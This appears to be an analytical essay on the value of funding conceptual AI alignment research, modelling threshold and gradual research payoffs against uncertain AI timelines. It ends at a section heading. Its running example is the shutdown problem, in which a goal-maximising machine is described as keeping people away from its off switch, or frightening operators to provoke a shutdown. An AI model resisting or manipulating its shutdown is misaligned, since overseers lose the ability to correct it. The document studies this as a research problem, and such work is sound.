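# The value of funding conceptual alignment research when AI may arrive soon: threshold payoffs, gradual payoffs and work that AI systems could finish

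## The funding question and the parts of the calculation

AI alignment is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing models. Conceptual alignment research is the theoretical part, which uses definitions, proofs and thought experiments to study what agents, goals, decisions and safe delegation are. Its best-known line, agent foundations, studies idealised agents mathematically, in the hope that the results will hold for AI systems much more capable than present ones. The work is cheap because it needs salaries but hardly any computing. Funders still have to decide whether it is worth the money, which is hard because the work may be useless until someone finishes it, and nobody knows how much time remains before much more capable AI arrives.

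The shutdown problem is a representative example of conceptual alignment research. Suppose a machine with an off switch always picks the action it expects to score highest at some task. It scores nothing when it is off, so if it is capable enough, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Awarding points for a shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. If the award exceeds the score for the task, the machine has a reason to provoke a shutdown, for example by frightening its operators. If the award is smaller, the machine still has a reason to resist. If the two are exactly equal, the machine won't resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put switches on other machines it builds. Theorists would like a general rule for scoring actions under which a machine does its task, neither prevents nor provokes a shutdown,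 maintains its switch and puts switches on the machines it builds. None of the existing proposals is generally accepted.

An engineer cannot do much with half of such a rule. A scheme that works except when the machine builds a successor may fail in exactly the situation the switch was meant for. A proof with a gap has the same problem. Conceptual research is therefore the usual example of work that may have no value until it is complete, though whether the whole field is like that is a separate question.

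### The dispute over whether there is time

In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, now thinks too little time remains for it to have much impact. Manheim calls this conclusion "at best premature". His account of Yudkowsky's view is second-hand and gives no probabilities. The argument as reported needs two premises, that little time remains and that unfinished theory does little good, and Manheim disputes both.

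On unfinished theory, Manheim points out that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational research identified years earlier, and that its arguments keep appearing in policy discussions. When readers pressed him for examples, he named Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He sees it behind later work on goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. One reader objected that the early work on Goodhart's law was not mathematics. Manheim replied that the reader was defining "mathematical" too narrowly, which seems fair if the question is whether to fund conceptual work of any kind. The examples show that later work took up some of the ideas, but they are weak evidence of how much the theory helped, because experimenters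 might have run into the same problems a little later without it.

Manheim argues that short timeline estimates depend on the assumption that policy will fail to slow AI development. He adds that a short timeline makes every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but it helps his case only if conceptual work suffers no more than the alternatives, and work that is useful only once it is finished probably suffers more. His other argument about time looks stronger. Policy, human oversight and ordinary engineering might keep the first human-level systems under control for a while, optimistically for a decade or two. Strongly superhuman systems would come later, and he does not expect ordinary methods to control them. In that case, researchers would still have time to develop the theory well after human-level AI arrives.

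Manheim also argues that language-model safety was no longer badly short of funds in 2023, and that the people suited to mathematical work were not equally suited to deep learning, so funding one took little from the other. A funder would have to check both claims again, since they describe 2023. He concedes that agent foundations is unlikely to produce safety directly within a few years, and that it would be foolish to underfund the work that the coming decade depends on.

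So Manheim's argument requires only a moderate chance that AI arrives late, or a moderate benefit from incomplete results. To calculate how large that chance or benefit must be, we first need some definitions.

### Payoffs, deadlines and what a grant buys

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

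The outcome of research depends on how much effort people have put in by the deadline, the date after which further human research can no longer affect how advanced AI turns out. The unit of effort is the researcher-year, one year of work by one researcher. A payoff function, V(R), gives the value of a total of R researcher-years on a scale from 0 for no benefit to 1 for a complete solution.

Two shapes matter most:

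- A threshold payoff, or step function, is zero until effort reaches a certain total and complete from then on. That total is the difficulty, D. In symbols, V(R) = 0 when R is below D, and V(R) = 1 when R is equal to D or above it.
- A gradual payoff, also called continuous, grows with each addition of effort. In the simplest version every researcher-year adds the same amount. A curve that climbs quickly and then flattens is gradual too.

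Nobody knows the deadline, so the calculation has to run over all the dates it might fall on. Let T be a possible deadline, P(T) its probability, and R(T) the total effort that researchers will have put in by then. The expected value of the whole research line is

EV = Σ P(T) × V(R(T))

with one term in the sum for each possible T. In words: take each possible deadline, work out how much research there will be by that date, look up how much good that amount does, multiply by the probability of the deadline, and add up the results.

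A funder does not buy the whole line, though. Most of the effort in R(T) will happen whatever the funder does. What a grant buys is marginal value, the change in the expected payoff that comes from a little more effort. For a grant that adds g researcher-years before the deadline, this is

ΔEV = Σ P(T) × [V(R(T) + g) − V(R(T))]

The difference between the two formulas is easy to overlook in an argument. A research line can be very valuable while a grant to it is worth almost nothing, for instance because others will finish the work anyway. A line with poor overall prospects can also be a good place for the next grant.

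The second formula makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the grant adds effort rather than replacing money from another funder. It treats all researcher-years as alike, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the research does not change the deadline. Manheim thinks this last assumption is safe because he counts mathematical work among the safety research least useful for building more capable systems. It is probably less safe for research on planning, search and decision-making, which interests people who want to build stronger agents as well as people who want to understand them.

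### What the published forecasts date

P(T), taken over all possible dates, is a timeline distribution. The forecasts of AI progress published in 2026, the obvious source for one, give dates that are more than twenty years apart and refer to different events.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,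 August 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

In November the group made a much larger change. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, at 35–65% before 2028.

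Funders have reason to treat this update with caution. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters say they published the update in a hurry and that the modelling may contain errors, though not errors large enough to overturn the main conclusion. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer for November. Progress may really have surprised them that much, but the change also suggests that a forecast of this kind can move by years within a single quarter.

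Others read the same period differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the fast forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than those forecasts imply. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, and Naam uses little Anthropic data, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

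The late end of the range comes from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. Panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

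Recent track records are some evidence against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable, which still seems right.

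The deadline for theory is different from all of these events. The closest match is the point of no return on Zvi's list of what people mean by "timelines", after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out in practice. The deadline could come before a Superhuman AI Researcher does, because a company needs time to turn a theoretical result into something it can build. It could come years afterwards, if governments impose a pause or if the stop-gap Manheim describes holds. AI systems might also continue the unfinished work, which would change the value of human effort before the deadline. A funder therefore has to use her own judgement to turn a forecast about coders or researchers into a P(T), and two funders who accept the same forecast can reasonably end up with different deadlines.

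### An example with invented numbers

The following inputs are round numbers invented for the calculation. They are not forecasts or estimates of the field's size.

Researchers have spent 200 researcher-years on a conceptual problem, and they will spend 50 more each year until the deadline. A funder thinks the deadline is 2, 8 or 20 years away, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The funder is considering a grant that would add 10 researcher-years in total, say five people for two years, so that all the extra work is done even if the deadline is only two years away.

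| Deadline | Probability | Researcher-years by then, without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 200 + 2 × 50 = 300 | 310 |
| 8 years | 0.3 | 200 + 8 × 50 = 600 | 610 |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,200 | 1,210 |

Half of the probability is on a date about as close as the fast forecasts suggest, and a fifth is on a date nearer to the expert panel's forecast. The grant is the same size in every row, but it makes up about 3% of the total at the early deadline and under 1% at the late one.

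With a threshold payoff, shortening the calculation by averaging the three totals can give a badly wrong answer. Their probability-weighted average is 570 researcher-years, which no deadline in the example produces. If the difficulty were 500, a calculation using the average would count the problem as certain to be solved, when the true chance is one half.

The table still lacks a payoff function. A threshold payoff requires a value for D, the number of researcher-years needed to solve the problem, and nobody can say in advance what that number is for an unsolved conceptual problem.

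## Why a threshold of unknown height gives a smooth expected payoff

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to make calculations about problems whose difficulty is unknown. He assumes a threshold payoff with difficulty D. His examples include economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which would also be hard but has a cost that people could estimate fairly well.

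D is fixed, but the funder doesn't know its value, so she has to assign probabilities to a range of possible values. Suppose she thinks D is equally likely to be 250, 700 or 5,000 researcher-years. With 240 researcher-years, there is no chance of success. The chance rises to one third at 250, two thirds at 700 and certainty at 5,000, so the one big step becomes three smaller ones. With a hundred possible values, the steps would be small enough to look like a smooth curve on a graph. The research will still either succeed completely or achieve nothing, because the curve only shows how likely the funder should think success is.

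Since only a solved problem counts, the expected payoff of z researcher-years is simply the probability that D is no larger than z.

### The log-uniform case

The exact curve depends on how the funder spreads her probability over possible values of D. For problems where people don't even know the order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt suggests a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of D within its range the same probability. D is then as likely to lie between 200 and 400 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. A uniform distribution from 200 to 20,000 would put half of the probability above 10,100, which amounts to a confident claim that the problem is very hard.

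The formula follows from measuring effort on a logarithmic scale. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. On the logarithmic scale the distance between them is ln(y/x), and the probability lies evenly along it. A total effort of z covers the first ln(z/x) of that distance, so

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve gives the marginal chance, the gain from one more unit of effort:

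marginal chance at z = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

In the running example, let D be log-uniform between 200 and 20,000 researcher-years. The upper limit is 100 times the lower, and ln(100) is 4.605. If the deadline comes in two years, researchers will have put in 300 researcher-years, and the chance of success is ln(300/200)/4.605, or 8.8%. Ten more researcher-years add about 10/(300 × 4.605), or 0.72 percentage points. The exact figure is 0.71, because the curve flattens slightly between 300 and 310. The same formulas give the figures for the later deadlines.

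| Researcher-years by the deadline | Chance of success | Gain from 10 more researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.8% | 0.72 points |
| 600 | 23.9% | 0.36 points |
| 1,200 | 38.9% | 0.18 points |

Every doubling of total effort adds 15 percentage points, whatever the starting total. The same grant adds half as much each time the total doubles, because it is a smaller fraction of the total. A funder unsure of the deadline would weight these rows by the probability of each date.

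The upper limit, y, is mostly guesswork, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. Raising y tenfold, from 20,000 to 200,000, would lower the gain at 300 researcher-years from 0.72 to 0.48 points, reducing the value of the grant by a third.

Nobody's beliefs are exactly log-uniform, since they would tail off at both ends instead of stopping abruptly at x and y. Cotton-Barratt admits this and defends the model as a quick approximation. In the case he sketches, the approximation is off by not much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range.

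### Point estimates of difficulty

If a funder replaced the distribution with a single best guess of 305 researcher-years, a grant that raised the total from 300 to 310 would seem to turn certain failure into certain success. She would credit the grant with the whole value of the solution, about 140 times what the log-uniform distribution gives.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post by finm (2024), warns against relying on a single estimate of how hard an unsolved problem is, particularly in work on AI. The difficulty may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Pierre Fermat could not have known whether his last theorem needed another six months of work or, as it turned out, more than three centuries. Someone who overlooks this uncertainty might argue that the world is not on track to solve a problem, that one more push would probably solve it, and that nearly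 all the value therefore depends on that push. finm doubts that people often make the mistake so openly, and recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work will probably not make the difference and doing it anyway if the small chance is worth the effort.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also make work look worse than it is. In the running example, the median difficulty is 2,000 researcher-years and the mean is about 4,300. A funder who took either figure as the actual difficulty would conclude that all three deadlines come too soon and refuse every grant, even though the chance of success is between 8.8% and 38.9%. This seems the more likely error for conceptual alignment research, since people usually complain that too little time remains.

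More uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the chance that a contribution is decisive. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) reaches the same result in a model where people each decide whether to help pay for something that requires a minimum number of contributors. If success is worth a lot to each person, the number who contribute exceeds the most likely threshold. Wider uncertainty then makes higher thresholds more probable, which gives more people reason to contribute. If success is worth little, wider uncertainty discourages them. Subjects in McBride's laboratory experiment followed these predictions only moderately well, though they contributed more when they thought their own contribution was more likely to be decisive.

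### Learning from failure so far

The lower limit in the running example is 200 because the first 200 researcher-years of work did not solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this kind of evidence by deleting the part of the distribution below the effort already spent and scaling up the rest until it adds up to 1.

Suppose that before anyone started, the funder would have considered D log-uniform between 20 and 20,000. That range covers three factors of ten and gives each a probability of one third, close to the 30% that Cotton-Barratt suggests as the most a truly ignorant person should give to any tenfold range. The failure of the first 200 researcher-years rules out the lowest third. What remains is the distribution in the example, with every surviving value 1.5 times as probable as before. In general, after z units without success,

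chance of success from the next unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

At 200 researcher-years, this gives 1.09 points for the next ten. If researchers have still failed after 300 researcher-years, it gives 0.79 points for the next ten. This is slightly more than the 0.72 above because it assumes that the first 300 were not enough, whereas today there is an 8.8% chance that they will be. A funder deciding today should use 0.72.

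The rule assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. This is safe for the Goldbach conjecture but less so for conceptual alignment research, where theorists might disagree for years about whether a proposed shutdown rule solves the problem. The lack of an accepted solution is therefore weaker evidence there that D exceeds the effort so far.

A funder who cannot name even an upper limit needs another distribution. Cotton-Barratt argues that complete ignorance of scale, combined with failure so far, leads to a Pareto distribution, whose tail goes on forever. After z units without success, the chance from the next unit is

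α / z

where α determines how quickly the tail thins out. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed the same distribution in a paper on predicting AGI. As MIRI's *New Paper* announcement explains, they were estimating when people would clearly see how much progress was still needed, which could be well before AGI itself. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was long the main home of agent foundations.) They concluded that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to prepare for the near future than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

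Both formulas divide by z, so the next unit of effort matters less when people have already put in a lot. If work keeps failing under a log-uniform distribution, each further doubling of effort is more likely to succeed as effort approaches y, because y is enough by assumption. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that the next doubling succeeds stays the same however many have failed.

The choice makes a modest difference in the running example. Setting α to 0.30 gives a Pareto distribution that starts at 200 and has the same median, 2,000. The chance of success by 300 researcher-years is then 11.5% instead of 8.8%, and the grant adds 0.89 points instead of 0.72, even though a quarter of the probability now lies above 20,000. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can judge the width of a range more easily than they can judge α. When a reader asked him whether the difficulty of any set of solved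 problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he cited Fallenstein and Mennen's justification but did not name such a set.

### A gradual payoff with the same expected value

Now suppose the payoff is gradual, and the benefit at each total is certain to follow the curve derived above. At 300 researcher-years, the world gets 8.8% of the benefit of a full solution. This has the same expected value as the threshold case, where the world has an 8.8% chance of the full benefit.

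The two curves are equal at every total, so a grant adds the same expected value under both. With a two-year deadline, that value is about 0.72% of a full solution. The grant's value is also equal under both curves whatever probabilities the funder gives to the deadlines. Any threshold of unknown height can be matched by a gradual payoff in this way, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer one to the other.

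This weakens the argument, which Manheim disputes, that too little time remains for conceptual research to have much impact. The all-or-nothing payoff supports that conclusion only if D is very probably larger than the effort researchers can put in before the deadline, and people who make the argument should defend that assumption directly.

Economists knew of this equivalence from studying public goods. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, credit it to Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano, who had considered a firm fighting a court case that would set a precedent for others. The firm doesn't know how much it must spend to win, but its chance of winning rises with its spending, so that chance can be treated as the quantity of a good that the money produces. In *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), Nitzan and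 Romano showed that with enough uncertainty about the cost, people acting in their own interest always contribute too little, as in the standard result for goods that come in any quantity.

The equivalence holds only if the same curve applies at every deadline. A funder might think alignment theory is harder if AI arrives early, perhaps because the systems are less well understood. She would then need a separate curve for each deadline, though each could still have a gradual counterpart.

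This result also covers only the average payoff, and the possible outcomes are very different. If work stops at 300 researcher-years, the threshold leaves a 91% chance of no benefit, while the gradual payoff guarantees a small one. A funder who wants to be confident of achieving something will prefer the gradual payoff, but one who wants the best chance of a complete solution will prefer the threshold.

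She will also learn much less along the way if the payoff has a threshold than if it is gradual. After two years and 100 more researcher-years without a solution, her median estimate of D rises from 2,000 to about 2,450, which is hardly enough to change a decision. If the payoff were gradual, she could check whether the work had delivered the benefit she expected, then expand or end the programme. The formula for a single grant leaves out the value of being able to make that change.

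The two models also differ in what unfinished work is worth. If researchers abandon a theory after 90% of the necessary effort, their work is worth nothing under the threshold model unless someone else finishes it, while under the gradual model people can already use what the researchers achieved.

### Where the model breaks down

In the log-uniform model, the chance of success per researcher-year is highest at the start of the range, so in the example the next ten researcher-years are more likely to succeed than any later ten. Researchers often know this is wrong because they can see that they are nowhere near a solution. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion, where we can be practically certain that another $100 won't solve the problem today.

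He argues that this matters less than it seems, because a grant made now raises the total number of researcher-years at the deadline. Suppose researchers are sure the next 50 researcher-years will not be enough. The range of possible thresholds then starts at 250, and ten extra researcher-years at a total of 300 add 0.76 points, slightly more than before. Ruling out an early solution makes the remaining possibilities more likely, including the ones where the grant is decisive.

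The minimum difficulty is the effort below which one is sure the problem cannot be solved. The result is different if this minimum exceeds the total effort spent by the deadline. The table shows what the same ten researcher-years add for three values of the minimum, with the upper limit still at 20,000.

| Minimum difficulty | Total of 300 | Total of 600 | Total of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 points | 0.36 points | 0.18 points |
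| 400 | 0 | 0.43 points | 0.21 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 points |

Raising the lower limit from 200 to 400 affects the grant's value at the early deadline more than a tenfold change in the upper limit does. It makes the grant worthless if the deadline is two years away and somewhat more valuable if the deadline is later. The minimum difficulty therefore deserves more attention than the maximum, and researchers can probably estimate it better, since they know which intermediate results are still missing.

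Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a similar method. It starts from very general assumptions and updates on the failure to build AGI so far. According to the report, one can easily add a belief such as "AGI will not arrive in the next six years, but after that we don't know".

Routine work that has to accompany the discovery can also set a minimum difficulty. Cotton-Barratt imagines a task with a predictable part of difficulty 1,000 and another part of unknown difficulty. If the unknown part were log-uniform between 10 and 10,000, half of the probability would lie between 1,010 and 1,316. The first thousand units of work would have no chance of success, and the next few hundred would have a very good one. A known but slow method sets a maximum difficulty instead. If everyone knew that 100,000 units of routine work would solve the problem, much of the probability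 would be at that figure, with the rest on possible shortcuts.

Some problems can't be solved with any amount of effort, and finding a single rule for safe shutdown might be one of them. Cotton-Barratt advises calculating as if the problem were solvable, then multiplying the result by p, the funder's probability that it is. If p is 0.5, the 0.72 points become 0.36.

Failure can then rightly make a searcher more hopeful about the next attempt but less hopeful overall. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, and is otherwise somewhere else. As you open empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk falls from 80% to 67% after four drawers and 33% after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then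 33%.

In research, each doubling of effort corresponds to opening a drawer. If the problem in the running example has a 50% chance of being solvable, the first doubling, from 200 to 400 researcher-years, has a 7.5% chance of success. After 2,000 researcher-years without success, the chance that a solution exists has fallen to 33%, but the chance that the next doubling finds it has risen to 10%. Every drawer takes the same time to open, but each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so the chance of success per researcher-year has fallen to less than a seventh of what it was at 200.

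A search may also be hard to abandon. In the model of *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), a researcher can look for an answer in several places, such as soil and water when the target is a parasite, and failing in one place makes her more confident that the answer is in one of the others. Once she starts, she stops only when she finds the answer, so the search may go on forever.

Signs of progress can also mislead. Researchers often divide a large question into parts, but Cotton-Barratt warns that one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Suppose theorists divide the shutdown problem into four parts. Three take 50 researcher-years each, and the last, getting the machine to put shutdown switches on the machines it builds, takes 5,000. A progress report after 150 researcher-years could show three of the four parts finished, though 97% of the work would remain.

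The model also assumes that a solution is worth the same whether it was easy or hard to find. To show how this can go wrong, finm describes a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One puzzle is almost impossible and pays $1,000, and the other is trivial and pays $1. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the roughly one-half chance of solving the puzzle gives an expected reward of about $250. The true figure is less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve. If easy answers to conceptual questions tend to be less useful, the 8.8% in the example overstates the expected benefit in the same way.

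### How much tractability can vary

The formulas depend on the range of possible difficulties only through its logarithm. Kwa (2022) uses this to derive the title claim of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as a typical value.

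A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of a solution. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. He would expect a thousand times the present effort to give humanity far better than a 10% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis, for example. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important problems that easy are rare. So most of the problems people seriously consider should lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, which is a hundredfold range.

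The running example, at 15% per doubling, is close to Kwa's baseline. Widening the log-uniform range would make it ten times less tractable only if the upper limit were 10²⁰ times the lower one. A funder who dismisses a conceptual problem as a thousand times less tractable than an engineering problem therefore needs a stronger reason than its unknown difficulty.

Cotton-Barratt (2014) had reached much the same view earlier in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which splits tractability into three factors: the chance that the problem is solvable, a correction for whether success is plausible at the present level of effort, and 1/ln(y/z). Either of the first two can be close enough to zero to make the work worthless. The third is unlikely to change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

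Cotton-Barratt's calculation values research because it brings a solution sooner. For nuclear fusion, he assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's. Each extra dollar then yields about $22. Conceptual alignment research is different if a solution that comes after the deadline is useless. In his reply to finm, he names problems that need a solution by a particular time as the main exception to his approach.

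Kwa's argument assumes roughly logarithmic returns, and he lists cases where this assumption fails. Some problems may be impossible. Others have different returns. For example, a pile of rubbish in a backyard shrinks in proportion to the money spent on hauling it away. One commenter pointed out that logarithmic returns are an assumption for people who know nothing else about a problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine, but everyone could see that going from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well succeed.

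The exception most relevant to conceptual alignment research is a problem that nobody knows how to approach. Kwa takes this idea from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity because it had no way to begin. A commenter cited Rob Bensinger as saying that MIRI saw no promising way to approach the core problem of AI risk. This account is second-hand and dates from around 2022, but MIRI had more reason than most to be hopeful about such work.

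Whether this should push the chance of success far below Kwa's range depends on how new ideas arrive. The discussion under his essay used the example of a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One side thought only strong evidence could justify putting her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below a few percent. The other thought less than 1% was reasonable if she had tried every tool she knew and could not learn any more. A research field is more like a student with access to a library, because it can learn new methods, though it might need a lot of time to learn them.

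Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, objects to careless uses of the hundredfold range. (ITN BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations that multiply a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.) A line of work may be able to solve only part of a problem, however much money it gets. Lizka doubts, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero.

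The range can also make a grant look better when nothing about it has changed. Suppose a funder estimates the value of work on a shutdown rule, then describes the same work as a contribution to "solving alignment", which would be a thousand times as valuable. If she assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of a hundred, the grant now looks ten times better. To avoid this, she has to use one definition of the problem throughout. In the running example, a payoff of 1 must mean solving the conceptual problem on which researchers have already spent 200 researcher-years.

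## Gradual and S-shaped payoffs, and which shape fits conceptual research

The smooth curve for a single problem represented a funder's uncertainty about when the one big payoff would come. The benefits themselves can also arrive gradually. There are several ways to model this, and the time when a grant appears to do the most good depends heavily on which one is used.

### Logarithmic returns across a field

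In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single problem with a field of many separate problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. He excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than any other.

Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems that take between 100 and 1,000 units of effort as problems that take between 10 and 100. The harder group costs about ten times as much to solve and brings about the same total benefit. Every doubling of effort therefore adds roughly the same amount:

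V(R) ≈ b × log₂(R/R₀)

Here b is the benefit from each doubling, and R₀ is the effort at which the pattern starts.

Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before. The hardest takes 125 units, and all 100 together take about 2,610. (He gives the total as 2,484, which is the sum for only 99 problems.) If researchers go from easiest to hardest, each doubling of effort solves about 14 more problems. If they can't tell which problems are easy, they might divide their effort equally among all unsolved ones.

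| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, effort divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

Dividing effort equally among the problems solves fewer of them, and the returns fall more slowly. Logarithmic returns would make the next unit of effort half as valuable at 2,000 units as at 1,000. With equal division, its value falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because fewer problems remain and each gets a larger share of the work. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this departure from the logarithmic pattern is mostly an artefact of the model, since a field usually finds new questions as it answers old ones. He also argues that researchers who knew every problem's difficulty and benefit in advance, and always chose the one with the most benefit for the effort, would still get roughly logarithmic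 returns over a middle range. The logarithmic pattern is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field.

The curve has the same shape as the one for a single problem of log-uniform difficulty, but here the benefits arrive gradually as the work proceeds.

This depends on the problems having separate benefits that add up. If the 100 problems were steps in one proof that was worthless until every step was finished, the field would have a threshold payoff at 2,610 units. After 2,000 units, researchers would have solved 94 of the 100 problems and produced nothing useful. Much of the disagreement about conceptual research is about whether its problems are closer to separate contributions or to steps in one proof.

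### Safety knowledge that scales down the danger

Research might instead remove a certain fraction of the remaining danger each time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI and doing safety research. The paper is a preprint by a single author and has had no peer review. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate per month at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it already:

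hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the current model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a model in use, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard of every later model.

In the paper's scenario, the danger of using the final model must fall about 57-fold, or 5.8 halvings, to meet a monthly limit on risk. If all computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the company would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months the scenario allows. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

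Each halving of the danger makes people safer, but the limit works like a threshold. Five halvings would cut the danger from the final model by 97% but leave it at 1.8 times the limit.

A funder probably cares more about the chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. If the hazard over the period adds up to H, that chance is e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which makes H about 1.39. The table shows what happens if extra safety knowledge repeatedly halves H, starting from 1.39 and from a much worse value of 10. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all the extra knowledge is in place before the danger begins.

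| Extra halvings | Chance of safety, starting from H = 1.39 | Chance of safety, starting from H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 71% | 8% |
| 3 | 84% | 29% |
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 5 | 96% | 73% |

From the milder starting point, each halving helps less than the one before. From the worse one, the first halving adds less than a percentage point, and the fourth adds 25 points. A little more knowledge does the most good when H is 1, where the chance of safety is 37%. The same model can therefore give diminishing returns or an S-shaped curve, depending on how bad the situation is at the start.

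Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. In Gan's scenario, a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of independent risk assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan models the system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reach 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same figures and describes them as a scenario, not as estimates.

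The model also treats all safety research as one stock of knowledge that protects people immediately and keeps protecting them as AI improves. Conceptual research might keep its value as AI improves, because it is meant for systems far more capable than present ones, but its critics doubt that it protects anyone immediately.

### The logistic success curve

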